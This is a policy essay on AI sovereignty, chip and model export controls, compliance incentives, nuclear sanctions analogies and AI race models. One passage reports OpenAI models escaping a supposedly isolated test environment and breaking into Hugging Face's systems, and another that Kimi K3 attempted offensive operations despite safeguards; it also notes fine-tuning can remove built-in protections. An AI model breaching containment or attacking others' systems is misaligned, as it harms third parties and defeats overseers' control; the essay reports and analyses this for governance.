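| Chip export licences | Mainly the United States | Mostly security conditions | No | Partly, by limiting large-scale use |
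| Access to the European market | European Union | Risk assessment and notification | Yes | It can stop sales but not recall copies |
| Authority over local companies | California, soon joined by New York and Illinois | Published frameworks and incident reports | Yes | It can penalise a developer but not recall copies |
| Licences for hosted models | United States | A new filter and earlier official access at Anthropic | In practice, yes | No |

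The points in the supply chain where governments have the most control have produced the weakest safety rules. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe American chip restrictions as an effort to contain China's progress in AI. Since then, Washington has eased the restrictions in return for a tariff and assurances that American customers will still get enough chips. The UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China. These conditions mostly concern security, money and alliances, not how a buyer tests its models. Restricting chips can still reduce risk by limiting how many developers can train the largest models, but a government choosing conditions for safety would probably have asked for more.

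Binding safety duties have come from control over market access and from local authority over developers. The European Union makes very few AI chips, but the Commission can demand risk assessments from American developers because they want European customers. California has authority over many frontier developers because their headquarters are there. A country that controls no chokepoint in the supply chain can still influence safety if its market is large enough that developers don't want to leave, but a small country acting alone has much less of this influence.

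American export controls don't apply to an American company that trains a dangerous model for American customers. The federal government has no comprehensive AI law. It has opposed state rules on frontier developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed such a law, the government with the most leverage over foreign developers might have few binding safety rules for its own. Other governments would then have good reason to doubt that American conditions on chip exports were about safety.

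Releasing a model's weights publicly weakens every point of leverage in the supply chain. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Safeguards inside the model also offer little protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in the British and American tests. Ansari adds that users can remove a model's built-in protections by training it further, although controls run by an outside platform can survive.

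Chips still give some leverage after a model's weights are published. An organisation that wanted to run thousands of copies of a large model would need many accelerators or a cloud provider. But a small group might need only one system, and 64 accelerators are far easier to hide than 37,000. Safety rules for dangerous open-weight models therefore have to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

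### Control at the model layer

Some governments may prefer to control access to finished models. The June 2026 directive showed how quickly this can work, whereas withholding chips from a country with a large stock may take years to have an effect. Officials can also judge what a model does instead of using training computation as a rough guide, so they can cover models that became dangerous through better algorithms or longer reasoning. They can lift the restriction once the developer fixes the problem.

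Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while people are using them, and found that major companies already use the underlying technology for 15. But none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Controls on model use work best for hosted models whose providers cooperate.

According to Tech Policy Press, the US government has not openly chosen between restricting a model only if it gives an adversary abilities that other models don't already provide and restricting any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the narrower test, since other models could reproduce the disputed results. That test avoids burdensome restrictions that achieve little. The broader test is easier to apply and lets a government act before an ability spreads, when acting is still useful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government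 body, already tests frontier models before release, but Tech Policy Press argues that the US lacks a published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, likewise criticises the reliance on export law because companies can't predict what officials will forbid without a proper legal framework. I think this is the strongest objection to the June directive as a safety measure, because developers can't prepare for a test whose criteria they don't know. A published standard would fix much of the problem without giving up control over access.

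An objection that is harder to fix is that restrictions on public access do nothing about what happens inside the developer's own laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. *Sovereign by necessity?* blames poor containment and argues that regulators pay too little attention to how companies deploy their models. A licence for foreign customers would not have prevented the intrusion, but rules on training or internal testing might have. A regulator could apply those rules only if it knew the model existed.

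Controlling models can also reduce a government's leverage. Froman expects some countries to choose domestic or Chinese open models, even if they are worse, because Washington has shown that it can withdraw the best American ones. American model controls, including any that Washington might later impose for safety, would no longer reach users in the countries that switch.

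## Does partial autonomy make a state more willing to cooperate on safety?

The effect of partial autonomy depends on why the state would cooperate. A government may obey a safety rule because it fears losing its chips or models, accept one in return for access to them, or adopt one to protect itself from accidents and misuse. Partial autonomy, which means national control of some layers of the supply chain or of a weaker substitute, makes threats less effective. But it can also improve a state's bargaining position and give it more to contribute if it chooses to cooperate.

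### Cooperation under threat

Suppose a state that controls most of a country's chip supply demands that the country's developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. In the simplest model, the country obeys if

cost of the rule < probability of a cut-off × loss from the cut-off

Suppose the country spends $10 billion a year on AI computing and the rule would cost it $2 billion a year in delays and extra work. Its government thinks refusing would mean a 25% chance of losing the dominant supplier for a year. The size of that loss depends on the country's fallback, meaning the share of its computing that comes from sources the dominant state can't block. The table applies the formula for the cost of losing a supplier, with an elasticity of substitution of 5.

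| | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing after a cut-off | 2.1 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| Extra cost over the year | $11.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Expected loss from refusing | $2.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Response to a rule that costs $2 billion | Obey | Refuse |
| Probability of a cut-off that would make it obey | 18% | 33% |

The rule and the threat are the same in both columns, but the country stops complying when it has ten percentage points more fallback. The supplier state could restore compliance by raising the probability of a cut-off from 25% to 33% or by asking for a less demanding rule.

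The reversal happens only when the rule costs between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion. A yearly security report that cost a few million dollars would be worth filing with either fallback. The result also depends on elasticity. If the elasticity were 2, a year's cut-off would cost $190 billion with the smaller fallback and $57 billion with the larger one, so the country would obey in both cases. The formula overstates these losses, because a country would use less computing rather than pay such sums.

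The model also assumes that obedience guarantees supply. If the supplier state might cut the country off anyway, the benefit of obeying depends on how much it lowers the chance of a cut-off. Suppose that chance is 25% after a refusal and 10% after obedience. Obeying then saves the more dependent country an expected 15% of $11.1 billion, or only about $1.7 billion, so it too refuses the $2 billion rule. The June 2026 directive gave allied governments a reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a cut-off after obedience, because their citizens lost access to Fable 5 even though the governments had broken no rule.

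### Did dependence deter nuclear weapons programmes?

Nuclear weapons have a much longer record than AI. From the 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that required penalties for countries that tried to acquire nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) tests whether countries that depended more on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme. It combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

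Miller found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had deterred dependent countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes but had rarely stopped programmes already under way. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book on the subject, reports that sanctions against ongoing programmes succeeded in three of 22 cases. We should expect a low rate if threats work, because the governments with the most to lose never start, and those that face sanctions have already decided to bear them. Brown University's profile of Miller, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

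South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes they had already started. Miller argues that they began before new US laws made American threats credible, and so had not expected to be punished. The governments that pursued weapons after the 1970s were mostly insulated and inward-looking. This fits the compliance model, since a state with little to lose from a break with the United States can more easily refuse.

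The evidence has limits. Miller's measure of dependence covers trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. South Korea risked losing its protection against North Korea, a far greater loss than a shipment of chips. Other barriers to nuclear weapons also arose at about the same time, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and suppliers of nuclear equipment began coordinating their export rules a few years later. Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for treaty membership, but the reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann suggests the comparison of periods before and after 1976 may still reflect some of the treaty's effects.

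Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This may be the most important difference for AI, because a country that the United States refused to help with a bomb could seldom turn to the Soviet Union instead, whereas a country that loses access to American models can download Chinese ones. The nuclear record supports the claim that dependence produces obedience, but the United States alone could probably get less obedience over AI than that record suggests.

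Miller has since warned, in the CNAS commentary *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), that threats are losing their effect for a different reason. It describes four governments that the United States punished after they had limited their weapons programmes. Iraq dismantled its programmes but remained under sanctions until the invasion of 2003. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, although it secretly began enriching uranium, and the rewards it received were late or incomplete. Libya gave up its programme, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped overthrow its government. Iran was complying with its 2015 agreement when the United States withdrew. Bell and Tretter (2023) likewise expect Washington to have to "pay more" for nonproliferation agreements. In the compliance model, each of these cases raises the probability that a country that complies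 suffers anyway.

### Why a dominant state might limit itself

A state that supplies most of the world could try to preserve its leverage by promising not to use all of it. Clayton and colleagues show why this can benefit that state. In their basic model, a dominant state offers a service, such as international payments, that works better the more countries use it. Each country can also support a domestic alternative, which improves as more of its firms adopt it. Governments choose their policies before the dominant state makes its demands.

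Suppose the dominant state's service is worth 100 to a country, and a well-developed domestic one would be worth 70. If the country relies on the foreign service, the domestic one declines until it is worth only 60. The dominant state can then demand up to 40, which leaves the country with 60. The government expects this, so it blocks the foreign service and keeps 70, and the dominant state gets nothing. If the dominant state could bind itself never to take more than 10, the country would use the foreign service and keep 90, and both would gain.

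In the model, every country breaks away completely unless the dominant state limits itself. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme and expect only a tendency toward it in their more general version. The demands in the model are payments and concessions that benefit only the dominant state. A safety rule can also protect the country that obeys it, so governments may resent it less than an equally burdensome payment.

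For AI, a credible limit might be a short published list of reasons for cutting off chips or models, such as the theft of weights or a failure to test for specific dangers, with a procedure for appeals. Winning trade concessions would not be an accepted reason. The promise would be hard to believe at present, because Washington's framework for chip exports lasted four months and its conditions for selling the H200 to China changed from near-refusal to a tariff. Each change gives other countries a reason to invest in a fallback, which reduces what the United States can achieve when it has a serious safety concern.

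### Cooperation in exchange for access

A state can also accept safety rules in exchange for technology it wants. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which a leader and a laggard both do research, and some discoveries turn out to harm everyone. The leader can share part of what it learns if the laggard avoids the most dangerous research. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives states that renounce nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

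In this model, the bargain lasts because the laggard remains able to race on its own. If the leader paid in cash, the laggard would fall further behind until it could no longer race, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays strong enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can last even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

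Whether the leader and a laggard can reach an agreement depends partly on the distance between them. When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind not to compete. When they bring larger benefits and first place is very valuable, only a laggard close enough to threaten the leader can get an agreement, although in some cases a gap that is too small also prevents one. China, about three months behind in published models, comes closer to meeting these conditions than any other country. South Korea can't threaten to overtake American developers, but it could withhold memory chips, which may serve the same purpose.

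The Gulf states have made the largest deals of this kind in AI. According to Chatham House, the UAE used cheap electricity and a commitment to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure to secure OpenAI's first international Stargate data centre, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. In the May 2025 chip agreement, the UAE also promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it hosts and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements.

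These conditions concern who can use the chips and where they go. The published terms don't require either country to test models for dangerous abilities. They therefore show that a country will accept intrusive conditions to get access, but not whether it would accept safety rules.

Saudi Arabia also kept more room to manoeuvre than the UAE. Chatham House writes that the UAE has picked a side, while Huawei still supports government cloud services in Saudi Arabia. Having a Chinese supplier did not prevent Saudi Arabia from getting American chips, and it might even have helped if Washington wanted to draw the kingdom away from Huawei.

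Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop in June 2026, considers a broader version of this trade. Many countries could do most of their work with models that are merely good enough but would still want the best ones for a few purposes. The United States could guarantee them access in return for safety and security commitments. The memo lists three obstacles:

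- Many governments do not see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and without trust a guarantee counts for less than the ability to retaliate.
- The trade seems most workable with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Others have little to offer.
- Commitments about catastrophic risks mean little to governments whose immediate worry is that AI will displace workers in their informal economies.

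Partial autonomy helps with the second obstacle, because a country that controls a useful input has something to trade. It doesn't help with the first, and it may give a government less reason to want the guarantee.

### What autonomy adds to voluntary cooperation

The compliance model leaves out any reason to follow a safety rule for its own sake. Adding the country's other motives gives

cost of the rule + cost of being stuck in second place < expected loss from refusing + benefit of safer AI

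A country may fear that rules written by the leading countries will keep the others behind. Suppose this fear accounts for $1 billion of the rule's $2 billion cost in the earlier example. The country with the 15% fallback refuses because its expected loss from refusing is only $1.5 billion. If a domestic AI industry reduced the part of the cost due to fear to less than $0.5 billion, the country would obey again, even without counting any benefit from safer AI.

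Partial autonomy could also make a state more wary of safety cooperation, because a government with a promising national developer has more to lose from limits on training than one that buys everything abroad. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" control and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the race between the United States and China. Someone who sees the race that way may see safety rules from Washington as another form of control. Nobody has measured whether partial autonomy makes states more or less willing to cooperate overall.

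The case for autonomy is clearer for testing. A government that can run a model on its own machines doesn't have to rely on a foreign government or a developer to learn how dangerous it is. In June 2026, a government without testers had to choose between the Commerce Department's account of Fable 5 and Anthropic's. In July, British officials could measure for themselves how well Kimi K3 attacked computer networks. Testing also costs much less than independence in chips, since one system of 64 accelerators can run the largest open-weight models. A testing institute would barely reduce the damage from a cut-off, so it adds to a state's ability to cooperate without much weakening threats against that state.

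A state with its own AI developers also has companies that can agree to limits on their work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, which would have had no signatories without its national AI projects.

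The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own limits, so signing committed them to little. National law has also been cautious. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government set the threshold for its main safety duties at 10^26 operations. Training the national model A.X K1 used at most about 3% of that. South Korea has therefore accepted safety duties in principle, but the main ones don't apply to its best-known model.

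### What more developers do to caution

If more states build advanced models, they may also compete to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

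A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e is the enmity between the teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of

s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Each team has less reason to be careful when it has more rivals. A slightly lower safety level raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger affects the team's own result only if it was going to win anyway. With n teams, that happens one time in n.

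The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1, so that cutting corners matters about as much as skill. Each entry is the probability of a disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

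The percentages depend on the chosen settings and are not forecasts, so their direction is more informative. More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and less enmity makes it less likely. If national AI projects halved enmity but increased the number of teams from two to five, the risk of disaster would stay about the same or grow.

As an exception, adding teams to the model can reduce the risk of disaster when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 10 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of a disaster from 0.75% to 0.04%.

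Armstrong and colleagues focus on how many teams are racing, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) focuses on how far behind the second state is. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and in each period each state can wait or deploy a version of it. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

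The laggard waits when the two states are only moderately hostile or when it is very weak. If it then catches up, it starts to compete, and the danger rises. When the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because it has no other way to win, so catching up reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not take such risks to beat the United States to a weapon but that Russia might.

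Applied to AI, this suggests that a British or South Korean frontier developer would add some danger by joining the race. China looks more like the capable and hostile laggard, so export controls that keep it slightly behind could make it more reckless. That conclusion assumes AI is a single prize that one state wins for good, which may be wrong.

Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can increase total danger. In one of their examples with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is slightly higher, the laggard stays out. A safety improvement from 18% to 16% would therefore bring the laggard back in. Sharing safety methods is still likely to help when the improvement is large.

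Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines when competitors can stop. In their model, which they note may also apply to states, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. Suppose another month of work would increase a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. The firm would prefer to stop if its rival stopped too.

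If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a predictable point. If the news takes too long to arrive, both may continue until disaster. When each firm has too little trust that its rival would ever stop, both continue until disaster in every equilibrium. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can also give a firm a reason to wait for its rival to stop first.

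Being able to test models and inspect data centres could help a state to pause as well as to judge risks, because a government that can't check whether its rival has paused has little reason to pause itself. Information about who is ahead has a less certain effect. Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually increases danger, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads are decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety when they learn that they are close.

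*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe might be, because coming second is so bad for them. Its result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's largely because of what happens to those who don't finish first. If they can still live well, mutual restraint is possible. A leader that guarantees others fair access to its technology may therefore make its rivals more cautious, for a reason that Clayton and colleagues' model does not include.

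So far, most sovereign AI projects have not added a competitor to the race for frontier AI. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while other countries mainly want models for their own languages, industries and public services. A Thai-language model built on Qwen, for example, does not pressure other developers to skip safety tests. Theoretical models of an AI race will become more relevant if cheaper training lets these countries approach the frontier.

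Middle powers could also join forces. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep real technological choice. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams because one shared project would add one competitor instead of several. The Stanford memo warns, however, that Washington might treat an independent group as a security challenge and try to break it up with separate deals. Clancy and Naugle suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that once governments start to judge their own AI against their rivals' strength, they may also try to damage rivals' data centres, power or water supplies.

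### What governments did after the June cut-off

The Stanford memo summarises a workshop of experts from universities, companies and civil society, held on 17 June 2026, five days after the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is not a survey of governments. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that the main international reaction concerned the American "kill switch", although the episode had also drawn attention to dangerous abilities. Debates about sovereignty in middle powers rarely deal with large shared threats such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases or out-of-control AI agents. In the short run, then, a cut-off that Washington justified on security grounds shifted attention from safety to supply.

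The memo also suggests that sovereignty may increasingly deter cut-offs. A country that controls scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a large market can threaten to retaliate. The threat may work only once, because suppliers who have faced it will look for alternatives. A country that uses its leverage in a trade dispute may have none left when it wants to influence safety rules.

China's reaction to the June directive was mostly commercial, as when Z.ai advertised its new model as free of borders. There is little evidence that the cut-off changed Beijing's position on joint safety work. Chip controls had not ruled out earlier cooperation. In November 2023, China, the United States, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI. A year later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans,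 not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each state had its own nuclear weapons to restrain, and neither could have forced the other to agree.

We can learn almost nothing about autonomy's effect on cooperation from who signed the Bletchley Declaration, because countries at every level of dependence signed and none accepted a binding duty. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed another non-binding declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United States is the least dependent of the three and the United Kingdom the most, so motives other than autonomy clearly matter.

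The table shows what each of the five countries brings to the different kinds of cooperation. The entries are judgements based on the country's position in the supply chain.

| Country | Effect of a threat to cut it off | What it could trade | Developers it could restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weak, though it needs Taiwanese and South Korean factories | Chips and frontier models | Most frontier developers |
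| China | Weak, because it has already adapted to chip controls | Rare earths and open-weight models | Several, a few months behind the frontier |
| South Korea | Strong, but it could withhold memory chips | Memory chips | National developers below the legal thresholds |
| UAE | Strong | Electricity and investment | The developers of Falcon and K2-Think |
| United Kingdom | Strong | Skill in testing models | No British-owned frontier developer |

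China is the hardest country to coerce and does the most AI training after the United States, so it will probably accept limits only voluntarily or in exchange for something. The United Kingdom is easy to threaten but does little AI training, so its testers may contribute more to international safety than its compliance with limits would.

No government has publicly had to choose between accepting an AI safety rule and losing its chips or models. The compliance model therefore rests on trade theory and the nuclear record, and nobody knows how likely real governments think a cut-off is. The countries that have become more autonomous also differ in wealth, alliances and political systems, so comparing their safety policies would not isolate the effect of autonomy.

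A serious incident could change governments' priorities more than any of these factors. The Stanford memo suggests that if powerful models spread widely and caused harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure, national interests might shift toward shared safety. Governments would first have to agree on what caused the harm. If only American officials could examine the model, other countries might suspect the United States of looking for another excuse to restrict supply, so having testers in several countries would make a joint response more likely.
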